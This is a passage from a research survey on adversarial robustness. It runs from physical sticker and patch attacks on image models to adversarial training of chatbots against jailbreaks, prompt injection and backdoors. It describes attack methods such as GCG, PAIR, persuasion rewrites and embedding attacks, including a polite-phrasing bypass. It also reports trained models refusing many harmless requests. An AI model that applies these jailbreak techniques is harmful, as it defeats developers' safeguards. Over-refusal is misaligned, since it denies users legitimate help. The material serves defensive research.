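| smoothing | 98.2% | 62.5% | 62.0% | 36.3% | 24.7% |
| rectangles | 92.5% | 90.5% | 98.7% | 97.8% | 81.2% |

Noise training transferred inconsistently to patch attacks. It made faces easier to attack with a small patch, but on traffic signs it raised accuracy under a 10% patch from 58.6% to 70.2%. Rectangle training worked far better, although the sticker test used only 40 stop signs. It also protected much better against eyeglass frames, which aren't rectangular. The training rectangle covered about 10% of a face image, and protection held up fairly well against patches twice that size, but accuracy fell to 24.2% when the patch covered 25% of the image.

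Tong and Vorobeychik also worked on the PDF study, where feature-space training often protected against real attacks. The search in that study could make large changes, which noise training on images did not allow.

Wu and colleagues drew the frames and stickers onto digital images without printing them. They argue that their results are a lower bound on robustness to physical attacks, because those must also survive printing and changes of viewpoint. This is reasonable for the pattern on the sticker, but the angle and lighting of the whole object can also vary in real photographs, and the digital test left out that variation.

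### Unforeseen distortions

A defender who trains on rectangles still has to guess what form the attack will take. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduces ImageNet-UA, a benchmark that tests models on distortions they hadn't trained on. Its six attacks are L1 noise, elastic warping, changes to the compressed JPEG form of the image, simulated fog, simulated snow, and a striped texture called Gabor noise. The attacker optimizes each distortion, for example by choosing the direction and intensity of the snow.

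They scored a model against an attack A at six strengths, ε₁ to ε₆:

$$\text{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

Acc is the model's accuracy under attack, and ATA is the best accuracy achieved by training against A itself. A score of 100 therefore means that a model does as well as the best one trained against that attack. The table shows results on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Training limits are on a pixel scale from 0 to 255.

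| Training | Clean accuracy | Score against L∞ | Mean score, six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| normal | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L∞, limit 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L∞, limit 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L∞, limit 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, limit 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| L∞ 8 and L2 2,400 | 76.5% | 80.0 | 50.8 |

Training on norm balls made models more robust to the other distortions, with every trained model scoring at least twice as high as the normal one. But the L∞ test is a poor guide to which model is best, because the model with limit 16 does better than the one with limit 4 on that test and worse on the unforeseen attacks. A developer who relied only on the L∞ score would keep strengthening the training after it had begun to reduce robustness to other attacks.

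Training on both balls was hardly better than training on the L2 ball alone. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) shows that in some cases no amount of training can produce a model that resists two kinds of attack at once. Its examples have a label of +1 or −1 and two kinds of features. One strong feature usually equals the label. Many weak features each have a mean of η times the label, where η is very small, and predict the label only when combined.

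An L∞ attacker with a limit of 2η can shift all the weak features of a positive example so that they look negative, but can barely change the strong feature. An L1 attacker with a limit of 2 can flip the strong feature of a negative example without changing the weak ones. After either attack, the strong feature is usually positive and the weak features look negative. The two distributions are identical, so no classifier can tell a positive example under the first attack from a negative one under the second. Any classifier's error rate, averaged over the two attacks, is at least one half.

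Results on real images are less extreme. On CIFAR-10, a model trained on L∞ noise of 4/255 had 71.0% accuracy against that noise, but only 16.4% when the attacker could choose between L∞ and L1 changes for each image. Training on both raised this to 61.1%. A model that matched the separately trained models against each attack could have reached 66.2%. Robustness to two kinds of change separately doesn't guarantee the same robustness to mixtures of them. A model trained on both L∞ noise and small rotations or shifts had 65.7% accuracy when the attacker chose one kind of change, but 56.0% when the attacker could mix smaller amounts of both.

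On MNIST, training against all three norms produced a model that was less robust than gradient attacks suggested. It had learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold, so small changes had no effect and the gradient gave no useful direction for an attack. L1 and L2 attacks could push a few pixels past the threshold, but a gradient search couldn't find those changes. Attacks that don't use gradients cut accuracy to about 52%, so the relaxed space did contain failures that the gradient search had missed.

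Work since then has added more attacks but no general defence. *Position: Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) describes a later version of ImageNet-UA by Kaufmann and colleagues, who proposed 18 attacks but evaluated models on eight to save computation. It adds that little theory exists to predict which unforeseen attacks a defence will withstand. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) still describes the gains from training on several threats, changing the loss, enlarging the model or combining models as limited. Some researchers now plan instead to keep updating models as new types of attack appear, as in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025).

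### Perceptual distance

Another approach is to replace the norm with a measure closer to human vision. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, use a distance called LPIPS, which compares how a neural network responds to two images:

$$d(x_1,x_2)=\|\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\|_2$$

φ(x) collects the rescaled activations from the network's layers. The attacker still changes pixels, but in any way that keeps this distance below a limit. A slight warp of the image can be large in L2 distance because it moves every edge, but small in LPIPS distance because the picture looks almost the same.

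To check the measure, Laidlaw and colleagues showed people an original image and an altered one for a second each and asked whether they were the same. Across seven types of attack at three strengths, the share of people who noticed a difference correlated with LPIPS at 0.94. They then trained models against attacks within an LPIPS limit and tested them on five other attacks: L∞ and L2 noise, JPEG changes, warping and recolouring. In the column for all five, an image counts as correct only if the model withstands every attack.

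| Training | Clean accuracy | L∞ attack | Warping | All five | Perceptual attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| normal | 89.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| L∞ | 81.7% | 55.7% | 4.6% | 0.5% | 0% |
| L2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 22.8% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| perceptual | 72.6% | 45.0% | 51.3% | 32.5% | 2.4% |

Perceptual training more than doubled the accuracy against all five attacks without using any of them. It lowered clean accuracy by 16.5 points compared with normal training, and protected less against L∞ noise than training on that noise did. Under the strongest attack in its own relaxed space, the perceptually trained model was still only 2.4% accurate. Training on a relaxed space can evidently make a model more robust to narrower attacks well before it removes the failures in that space.

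The larger space still leaves out most physical attacks, because Laidlaw and colleagues aimed to cover changes that people cannot see. They note that patches can be visible, and a sticker on a road sign can be too, as long as it looks harmless to passers-by.

### Perturbation sets learned from data

Wong and Kolter's alternative is to collect examples of the changes that matter and learn a relaxed space from them. They train a generator g on pairs of images, such as the same scene under two kinds of lighting. The generator takes an image x and a short vector z, and outputs an altered version of x. The learned perturbation set is

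$$S(x)=\{g(z,x):\|z\|\le\varepsilon\}$$

The defender can search a ball of vectors z with the usual gradient methods, and each vector produces an image with different lighting or a different corruption. Wong and Kolter test whether this set contains the real changes by searching it for a close match to each altered photograph. They call the existence of these matches the necessary subset property, an approximate form of containment that the defender can measure on new pairs.

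The CIFAR-10 experiment used a set learned from 12 kinds of blur, weather and digital corruption. At the largest of three radii, a model trained on attacks within the set had 55.6% robust accuracy, compared with 17.8% for a model trained directly on the corrupted images and 23.6% for one trained on L∞ noise. These attacks came from the learned set, so the test favoured the model trained on it. A more independent test used three corruptions absent from training. The model trained on the learned set scored 89.9% on those, compared with 85.0% for training on the corrupted images and 68.1% for normal training. Its accuracy on clean images was 94.6%, less than a percentage point below normal training.

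The second set came from about a thousand real scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions. The task was to label the material at each point in a scene. Compared with training on the photographs themselves, adversarial training within the set raised accuracy under the worst lighting from 27.1% to 35.4%, but lowered accuracy under ordinary lighting changes from 45.2% to 41.7%.

This approach reduces clean accuracy much less than perceptual training does on CIFAR-10, but it needs matched pairs and covers only the kinds of change in those pairs. For example, pairs that differ in lighting don't cover stickers. At the largest radius in the corruption experiment, a quarter of the corrupted images also had codes outside the ball. Artificial corruptions may also be a poor substitute for real conditions. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) cites earlier evidence that, for models trained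 from scratch, robustness to artificial corruptions correlates only weakly with robustness to natural changes in the data.

### From simulation to print

Printing and photographing a new sticker at every step of an attack would take far too long, so attackers design stickers in simulation. They usually optimize the average result over many simulated views:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[L(f(t(x,\delta)),y)\big]$$

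Here δ is the sticker's pattern, t draws it onto the image x at a random angle, distance and brightness, and L is the loss of the model f. The simulated views form a relaxed space with the usual two defects: they can include colours no printer can reproduce, and leave out shadows or camera effects that a real photograph contains.

Some attacks still work in the real world. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that printed signs consistently fooled a commercial car's sign recognition on the road. Other attacks fail because printing alters them. *We Can Always Catch You* (2021) found that printed patches were darker than the digital originals, by an average of 30 on a scale of 255, and lost their finest details. One patch worked digitally but failed in print. When the researchers added the darkening and some blur to the simulation, they obtained a patch that worked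 in the real world.

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reported a larger test on commercial cars, covering 30 combinations of sign, attack method, source model and car. Only two had any effect, a success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks. Those papers had already shown the attacks working physically on models the attacker hadn't seen, so printing alone can't explain the drop. The researchers suspect that the complete recognition systems in cars present further obstacles. Yet some attacks succeeded every time against certain functions of these systems, including one for which the original paper had reported a success rate below 20%. Earlier tests therefore overestimated the danger for most combinations and underestimated it for a few.

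Later measurements show that a patch can lose most of its effect when printed. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), digital patches lowered the average confidence of object detectors from 0.97 to 0.66, but the printed versions lowered it only to 0.90, less than a quarter of the digital drop. The paper attributes this loss to changes in colour and noise from the environment, but it isn't clear that colour matters for every patch. In a digital test in *Brightness-Restricted Adversarial Attack Patch* (2023), adding the same amount to every colour value left the success rate at about 90%, while blurring the patch cut it from 89.4% to 47.8%.

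The angle of view also affects how well a simulation predicts a physical attack. A simple simulation pastes the patch onto a photograph as a flat image, while driving simulators such as CARLA render a full scene that may not match any real street. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reconstructs a real scene in three dimensions from photographs, attaches the patch to an object and renders it from new positions. Across seven scenes, agreement between predicted attack success and physical photographs averaged 99.30% for the reconstructions and 93.54% for flat overlays. Overlays are less reliable than their average suggests at close, oblique views, where they can predict high success even though the physical patch almost never works. Reconstruction is most useful for testing a fixed patch at a particular site, because someone has to photograph the scene first and it must stay mostly still.

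In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) tried to restrict the attack to physically achievable designs before optimizing. Their attacker puts a printed decal on a vehicle's roof to hide it from a model that analyses aerial images. They printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours to find which colours their printer could produce, and limited the decal to one flat panel. They also blurred the design to match what the camera could record. At 5.6 centimetres per pixel, a two-metre decal is only about 36 pixels across, so most of the detail in a design 256 points wide is lost.

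Replacing an evenly spaced digital palette with the printer's measured colours raised the attack's simulated success rate on three of six models that classify each pixel, but lowered it on two of four object detectors. Palettes with different hues but similar size, lightness and colour strength gave success rates from 0.035 to 0.136. The choice of printable colours can therefore greatly affect the attack's success, even if a uniform shift in colour does not.

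The physical test detected no transfer, but it was too small to rule it out. Its upper bound on the success rate was 0.133, while the simulation had predicted 0.121, so the decals may have worked as well as predicted or not at all. Other recent evidence is mixed. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports consistently high success after printing and deployment in real scenes. But *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) warns that physical studies often present isolated successes, which don't show how often a patch fails. Some studies skip the physical step, such as *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025), which tests its stickers on Street View images to avoid altering real signs.

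Many tests also lack a control. Shrestha and colleagues compared each decal with another of the same size and found that much of the decals' apparent success against object detectors came simply from having an object on the roof.

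## Training language models against perturbed word embeddings

Training text classifiers on a ball around their word embeddings greatly improved robustness in some experiments and barely changed it in others, apparently depending on the size of the ball. Since 2024, researchers have used similar training to protect chatbots against jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer requests its developer trained it to refuse.

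Anyone who downloads an open model can run it on vectors of their choice instead of text, so for these attackers embeddings are part of the real input space. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) found that embedding attacks get past a model's safety training more efficiently than searching for text or fine-tuning the model. The attacks also recovered information that developers had supposedly deleted from models. But someone who uses a chatbot through a website can only send text, so for them embeddings are a relaxed space.

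### Perturbing a prompt

Suppose a harmful request x has n tokens. The model turns them into n embeddings, and the attack adds a vector δᵢ of length at most ε to each one. The attack aims to make the model produce a target ŷ, such as the opening of a harmful answer. At each step, it computes the gradient of the log-probability of ŷ with respect to the perturbations, moves them slightly in the direction that raises it, and scales back any that are now longer than ε. After several steps, the developer trains the model to refuse the request despite the perturbations.

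Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, call this method CAT. It minimizes

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,\hat y)\sim D}\big[\log f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)-\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)\big]\;-\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_u}\big[\log f_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

where x + δ stands for the perturbed embeddings and f for the probability that the model gives a certain reply. The first part makes the refusal y more likely and the harmful answer ŷ less likely. The second part trains the model on ordinary conversations D_u, because otherwise it could do well by refusing everything. A variant called CAPO needs no ordinary conversations. It compares the model with its original version and aims for a fixed increase in the preference for refusing, so the model gains nothing by going further.

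The attack takes little compute because one gradient gives a useful direction for every coordinate at once. CAT takes 10 steps, each with one forward and one backward pass through the model. The standard search over tokens, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), adds a string of tokens to the request and improves the string by swapping tokens. The gradient only narrows the search to promising swaps, so GCG has to run the model on hundreds of candidates to find one that works. R2D2, an earlier method that trains on GCG attacks, needs 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes to produce one example.

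Xhonneux and colleagues estimate that R2D2 needs at least 299 times as much computation as their methods over a whole training run. The difference in processor time seems to be smaller. R2D2's developers reported 16 hours on eight A100 processors. A later team trained a model of the same size with CAT in under 7 hours on two, which is about a tenth of the processor time.

### Which prompts the ball contains

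Xhonneux and colleagues set the radius at 5% to 10% of the average length of a token's embedding. Two embeddings of average length would need a cosine similarity of at least 0.995 to be within 10% of that length of each other. Few tokens are likely to have such a close neighbour, so the ball around a prompt will usually contain no real prompt except the original. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking*, found that replacing each perturbed vector with the nearest token can recover exactly the original text, even when the perturbation was successful.

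The perturbation also leaves the number of tokens unchanged. A 12-token request with a 20-token GCG string attached has 32 embeddings, so it isn't a point in the same space as the original request. Rewriting a request as a story or a role-play changes its length and most of its tokens. Nearly all known jailbreaks therefore lie outside the ball, and a model could withstand every perturbation inside the ball and still fail on all of those jailbreaks.

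As with stickers on images, enlarging the ball wouldn't help, because a larger ball would also contain harmless prompts, which the model would learn to refuse. If CAT protects against jailbreaks, something the model learns inside the ball must also apply outside it.

### Evidence of transfer to text

Xhonneux and colleagues tested their methods on five open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, using 40 harmful requests from the standard HarmBench collection. Besides GCG, they used AutoDAN, which evolves jailbreak texts with a genetic algorithm, and PAIR, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request in response to the target's replies. CAT made every model more robust on average, although PAIR still often succeeded against two of them. A version of Phi-3 trained with CAPO withstood all the attacks. Fine-tuning Gemma in the same way but without perturbations did not make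 it more robust, so the perturbations were necessary.

They also trained versions of Gemma with different settings and found a correlation of 0.99 between the loss under embedding attacks and the loss under GCG. This is weaker evidence than it looks because, assuming they used the usual test, the reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that the correlation comes from only four models, all versions of Gemma. Beyer and colleagues compared models from many families and found a weaker correlation with a much broader set of text attacks.

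Xhonneux and colleagues also noticed that both their own models and the one trained with R2D2 tended to refuse commands, even harmless ones, but to accept the same requests when they began with "Could you please". The R2D2 model, for example, refused to tell a story but agreed to explain how to build a bomb when asked politely. HarmBench requests are mostly commands, such as "Tell me" or "Give instructions", so the models had partly learned to recognize a style of request.

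### Adding rewritten prompts

Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), in *MixAT*, tested CAT against a wider range of rewriting attacks. They then changed the training so that half of the batches start from a rewritten request instead of the original. The rewrites come from PAP, which applies 40 persuasion strategies, and the embedding attack then perturbs the rewritten text. If R(x) is the set of rewrites, the perturbed inputs come from

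$$\{\,x'+\delta : x'\in R(x),\ \lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon\,\}$$

The table shows the share of 40 HarmBench requests on which each attack succeeded. "Any attack" counts a request if at least one attack worked, including AutoDAN, the plain request and two attacks not shown here. The last column shows the share of 250 harmless requests that the model answered in a test for excessive refusals.

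| Model | Training | GCG | PAP | PAIR | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | none | 85% | 87.5% | 97.5% | 100% | 98.8% |
| Zephyr-7B | CAT | 12.5% | 25% | 55% | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| Zephyr-7B | MixAT | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 15% | 74.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | none | 47.5% | 45% | 67.5% | 90% | 98.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | CAT | 7.5% | 30% | 70% | 82.5% | 48.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | MixAT | 22.5% | 0% | 2.5% | 25% | 40.0% |
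| Qwen2.5-14B | none | 70% | 57.5% | 82.5% | 100% | 99.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | CAT | 5% | 30% | 72.5% | 92.5% | 52.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | MixAT | 5% | 0% | 7.5% | 15% | 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | none | 70% | 60% | 97.5% | 100% | 98.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | CAT | 12.5% | 27.5% | 65% | 82.5% | 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | MixAT | 7.5% | 0% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 47.2% |

CAT greatly reduced the success of GCG, although the strings that GCG adds lie outside the ball. It was much less effective against rewriting attacks, and it gave Llama-3 no protection from PAIR. MixAT nearly eliminated successful rewrites, including those from PAIR, which wasn't used in its training.

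The gain suggests that a ball around the original request misses the changes in a model's behaviour that come from rephrasing it. But training on PAP rewrites alone left Zephyr vulnerable to GCG, which had a 55% success rate, and at least one attack worked on 77.5% of requests. Dékány and colleagues also alternated between unperturbed rewrites and perturbed originals, which reduced the share of requests on which any attack worked to 22.5% on Zephyr and 37.5% on Llama-3. Perturbing the rewrites reduced it further, to 15% and 25%, a difference of only three to five requests out of 40. Most of the benefit therefore comes from training on both kinds of attack, and a smaller part from combining them in one example.

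MixAT was still weak against GCG on Llama-3. Adding a small share of GCG attacks to training reduced GCG's success rate from 22.5% to 2.5%, but raised the estimated cost from about $8 to $64. The "any attack" rate roughly doubled when Dékány and colleagues generated all the training attacks in advance against the original model.

Both methods made the models refuse many harmless requests, and MixAT caused more refusals than CAT on two of the four models. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, Qwen2.5-14B dropped from 85.3 to 71.8 with CAT and 62.3 with MixAT. But its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by only about two points. Xhonneux and colleagues explain that tests like MMLU can be misleading here because evaluators usually run them without the formatting that marks a conversation, and a model may refuse far more often when that formatting is present.

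The results for PAIR depend heavily on who ran it. Xhonneux and colleagues reported success rates of 10% against Zephyr trained with CAT and 40% against the R2D2 model. Dékány and colleagues tested the published versions of both models and found 42.5% and 7.5%, respectively, reversing the order. Forty requests are too few for precise estimates, but chance is unlikely to explain differences this large. PAIR's strength depends on which language model writes the prompts and how many attempts it gets, so a low success rate may reflect a weak attacker.

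### Giving more weight to hard examples

CAT and MixAT average the loss over the perturbed examples in a batch, so many easy successes can mask a few serious failures. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) proposes WARDEN, which gives harder examples more weight. An example with loss Lᵢ gets a weight proportional to exp(Lᵢ/τ), and WARDEN adjusts τ during training. If three examples have losses of 1, 1 and 3, the hardest gets 79% of the weight when τ is 1, but only 38% when τ is 10.

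WARDEN helped most where the original method still let many attacks succeed. With CAPO on Mistral-7B, it cut the average attack success rate from 44.1% to 20.6% and hardly changed the model's usefulness. On Zephyr, it cut the rate from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the share of 40 simple harmless requests that the model answered fell from 97.5% to 47.5%. With CAT on Llama-3, one version of WARDEN stopped the remaining successful attacks but reduced the share of harmless requests answered from 100% to 65%.

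These averages cover plain requests, jailbreaks written by people, AutoDAN and GCG. Zhang and colleagues didn't test PAIR or PAP, so it isn't clear whether WARDEN fixes CAT's main weakness. Reweighting doesn't add new kinds of attack to training, and the researchers note that it offers no guarantee against attacks that differ substantially from the training examples.

### A theory from in-context regression

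*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) offers an explanation for why perturbing embeddings can protect against attacks on the input. Fu and Wang study a model much simpler than an LLM, which must infer a linear rule from examples in its prompt. The prompt contains N pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), where yᵢ = w·xᵢ for some hidden vector w, followed by a new point x_q whose label the model must predict. A matrix W turns each point into an embedding, and a single layer of linear attention produces the prediction.

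In training, the attacker may move the embedding of each example by up to ε. At test time, the attacker instead changes the inputs, moving each of the last M examples by up to ρ. This imitates a suffix attack such as GCG. Fu and Wang prove that the expected squared error under this attack is at most

$$O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\right)+O(1)$$

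where the σᵢ are the singular values of W, which measure how strongly it stretches inputs in different directions. A larger training radius ε makes the first term smaller, provided that the singular values stay the same. They may not, because W is also trained, and if they grow in proportion to ε, the bound doesn't improve.

A case with one feature shows what the training does. Suppose x has variance 1, W is fixed at 1 and the prompt is long. Fu and Wang's formula for the trained model then reduces to

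$$\hat y=\frac{\hat w\,x_q}{1+\varepsilon^2}$$

where ŵ is the slope estimated from the examples. Larger perturbations in training therefore make the model less sensitive to its whole prompt. If the true answer is 2, the model predicts 2 without adversarial training, 1 when ε is 1, and 0.2 when ε is 3.

The effect of an attack shrinks by the same factor. If an attack would shift the untrained model's prediction by 5, the worst error falls from 5 to 3.5 and then 2.3 as ε rises from 0 to 1 and then 3. But if the attack would shift it by 0.5, the worst error rises from 0.5 to 1.25 and then 1.85, because the model gives poor answers even without an attack. The first term of the bound falls in both cases and the O(1) term hides the loss of accuracy, so a falling bound doesn't prove that the actual error falls.

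The proof also needs several assumptions that don't hold for a deployed chatbot: the inputs follow a normal distribution, the labels are exactly linear, and the attention layer starts with particular weights set to zero. The result applies to a model trained on a simpler loss that is an upper bound on the real one. The embedding must have no more dimensions than the input. Real language models meet this last condition if each token counts as a vector with one entry per vocabulary word, but such vectors aren't normally distributed.

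A deployed model has many nonlinear layers, and it fails by generating harmful answers rather than by making regression errors. The attack in the theorem shifts existing examples by a limited amount, whereas a jailbreaker can add tokens or rewrite the entire prompt. Fu and Wang argue that the two settings are similar because both use a matrix to turn inputs into embeddings, and because earlier research found that linear attention shares some properties with the attention in real models. The theory gives a plausible reason why CAT helps against suffixes, and perhaps also why it makes models less useful, but it doesn't predict which rewrites a chatbot will withstand.

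Fu and Wang also use the bound to design a method, ER-CAT, which adds a penalty on the variance of the singular values. They tested it on 100 harmful requests, trying each jailbreak prompt five times, and report the average success rate. The win rate below is how often a judge preferred the model's answers to ordinary questions over those of an older model.

| Model | Win rate, original | Win rate, CAT | Win rate, ER-CAT | GCG, CAT | GCG, ER-CAT | PAIR, CAT | PAIR, ER-CAT |
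|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% | 12.6% | 16.4% | 7.8% | 16.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% | 7.4% | 7.6% | 12.2% | 16.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% | 23.6% | 15.6% | 13.4% | 4.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% | 3.4% | 2.4% | 5.0% | 3.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% | 20.6% | 16.8% | 15.2% | 13.6% |
| Gemma-2B | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% | 18.0% | 16.0% | 4.4% | 3.6% |

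ER-CAT preserved much more usefulness on Vicuna and Mistral and made Llama-2 more robust, but on Llama-3.1 it reduced the win rate by 16 points for little gain. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new penalty, because the adversarial loss also had a weight of 0.1 in ER-CAT and 0.5 in CAT. The smaller weight alone could make a model more useful and slightly less robust. Changing the strength of the penalty from 0.2 to 1 had no consistent effect, which Fu and Wang attribute to the optimizer.

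PAIR looks much less dangerous here than in the tests by Dékány and colleagues, but it was also weaker against the original models. It succeeded against them on 21% to 64% of attempts here, compared with 67.5% to 97.5% of requests in the earlier tests.

### A failed trial against prompt injection

In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads for its user, such as an email or a web page. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) considered embedding attacks as a low-compute way to train models to ignore these instructions and complete the user's task, but switched to text attacks after a trial on Llama-3.1-8B.

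They built on training with fixed text attacks, which use a template to insert an unrelated instruction into the material. In the trial, they added ten vectors to each inserted instruction, starting from the embeddings of common words such as "the" and "and". They then adjusted the vectors for 5 or 10 steps to make the model more likely to obey the instruction. They tried both step counts with the vectors in three positions, for a total of six configurations. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems.

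| Training | Steps | Attack success | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | n/a | 98.1% | 46.5% | 82.9% |
| fixed text attacks | n/a | 1.8% | 46.7% | 84.4% |
| vectors scattered through the instruction | 5 | 7.0% | 45.3% | 82.6% |
| vectors scattered through the instruction | 10 | 4.4% | 40.4% | 79.8% |
| vectors between sentences | 5 | 3.3% | 45.2% | 83.0% |
| vectors between sentences | 10 | 2.2% | 25.9% | 69.7% |
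| vectors at the end | 5 | 4.4% | 46.7% | 83.5% |
| vectors at the end | 10 | 2.2% | 38.9% | 80.4% |

None of the six configurations did better than fixed text. Increasing the number of steps from 5 to 10 reduced attack success in every position, but it also damaged the model's abilities. When the vectors were placed between sentences, the MMLU-Pro score fell to 25.9%.

However, the trial measured attack success only with six fixed templates, which give little evidence about attackers who adapt. The model trained on fixed text failed on only 1.8% of these cases, but three adaptive attacks broke it on 84.6% to 95.1%. When Chen and colleagues trained with the same loss on strong text attacks, the success rate on the fixed test was slightly worse, at 2.3%, but the adaptive attacks succeeded on only 23.5% to 31.9% of cases. Anyone relying on the fixed test would have missed that improvement,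 so the trial could also have missed an improvement from training on embedding attacks. The jailbreak studies used attacks such as GCG and PAIR, which adapt to the model they target.

The fixed attacks succeeded slightly more often, perhaps because every training example in the trial contained the extra vectors, so none was a plain injection of the kind used in the test. Dékány and colleagues observed something similar with MixAT, where models could become less robust to plain harmful requests when too many of the training requests were rewrites.

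The number of steps can't be the main difference, because CAT also uses 10, and Xhonneux and colleagues got comparable robustness with a single large step. The size and location of the perturbation are more likely to matter. CAT keeps each existing token's embedding within a small ball, whereas the trial added new vectors and stated no limit on how far they could move. The damage from extra steps resembles the loss of usefulness that Xhonneux and colleagues found at larger radii, but the trial didn't test different limits.

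The loss function may also have contributed. The trial used DPO, which compares the trained model with the original, normally by giving both the same perturbed input. Xhonneux and colleagues found that training became unstable when the original model received the perturbed input, so CAPO gives it the clean one. If the trial applied its extra vectors to both models, its training may have been unstable for the same reason.

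Resisting prompt injections is harder than resisting jailbreaks in one respect, because the model has to keep using the rest of the material to complete the user's task. A model that refuses too readily can still do well against jailbreaks, where the right response is always a refusal. If training against embedding attacks makes a model less sensitive to its whole prompt, as it does in Fu and Wang's regression model, it could do more harm here than with jailbreaks. Chen and colleagues could check for a hidden benefit by running their adaptive attacks on the six models, starting with the three trained for 5 steps, which kept most of their abilities.

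## Training language models against perturbed hidden layers

Training on perturbed embeddings protected chatbots better against added strings of tokens than against rewritten requests. Latent adversarial training (LAT) instead perturbs a hidden layer, where the model has begun to combine words into meanings. Casper and colleagues want the model to withstand inputs that nobody foresaw during development, such as new jailbreaks and trojans, rather than attacks on the hidden state itself, which the developer doesn't expect. A trojan, or backdoor, is a behaviour that someone plants by tampering with the training data and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

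### The objective

Suppose f is the part of the model that turns an input x into a hidden state, and g is the part that turns the hidden state into an output. Untargeted LAT solves

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\varepsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

where y is the desired output. This is ordinary adversarial training with the perturbation δ added after f instead of before it. The adversary pushes the model away from y in whatever direction works best. In targeted LAT, the adversary instead looks for the perturbation that makes a specific bad output ỹ most likely, such as a harmful answer:

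$$\delta_i=\arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta),\,\tilde y_i\big)$$

The developer then trains the model to give y despite this perturbation. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) used the targeted version and perturbed only the prompt's hidden states.

No theory gives the right layer or radius, so developers find them by trial and error. Casper and colleagues chose layer 3 of 24 in a text classifier, layer 4 of 32 in a chatbot, and the output of the last convolutional block in an image classifier. Sheshadri and colleagues got better results from perturbing four layers spread through the network, each with its own limit. Neurons vary over different ranges, so a perturbation of a given length can be large for one neuron and small for another. Casper and colleagues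 tried rescaling distances to correct for this, but found no clear difference. They also clipped each perturbed activation to the range found in the current batch of examples, which excludes some activations that no real input could produce.

### One perturbation for many inputs

Casper and colleagues hypothesize that a model's later layers compress a vast range of inputs into a smaller set of concepts. If so, one perturbation that activates a concept could have the same effect as many different inputs, including some that nobody has thought of. *Latent Adversarial Training* makes the same argument about cases like Christiano's RSA-2048 example, where the adversary only has to change the model's internal state rather than factor the number.

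For example, suppose a phrase of three words triggers a harmful reply. Three neurons, a, b and c, each output 1 if one of the words is present. A later neuron computes h = ReLU(a + b + c − 2), which is 1 if the whole phrase is present and 0 otherwise, and the model gives the harmful reply when h exceeds 0.5. An adversary who can only write text has to guess the phrase. On a prompt with none of the words, an adversary who perturbs h has to raise it by just over 0.5. Perturbing a, b and c instead takes a vector of length more than 2.5/√3, or about 1.44.

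But training against this perturbation may not remove the backdoor. If the radius is 0.6, the model can withstand every perturbation by cutting the link between h and the harmful reply, or just by raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7. With the higher threshold, the real trigger still works because it sets h to 1. Training has then missed a realizable attack because it lies outside the ball, even though the adversary perturbed the right neuron.

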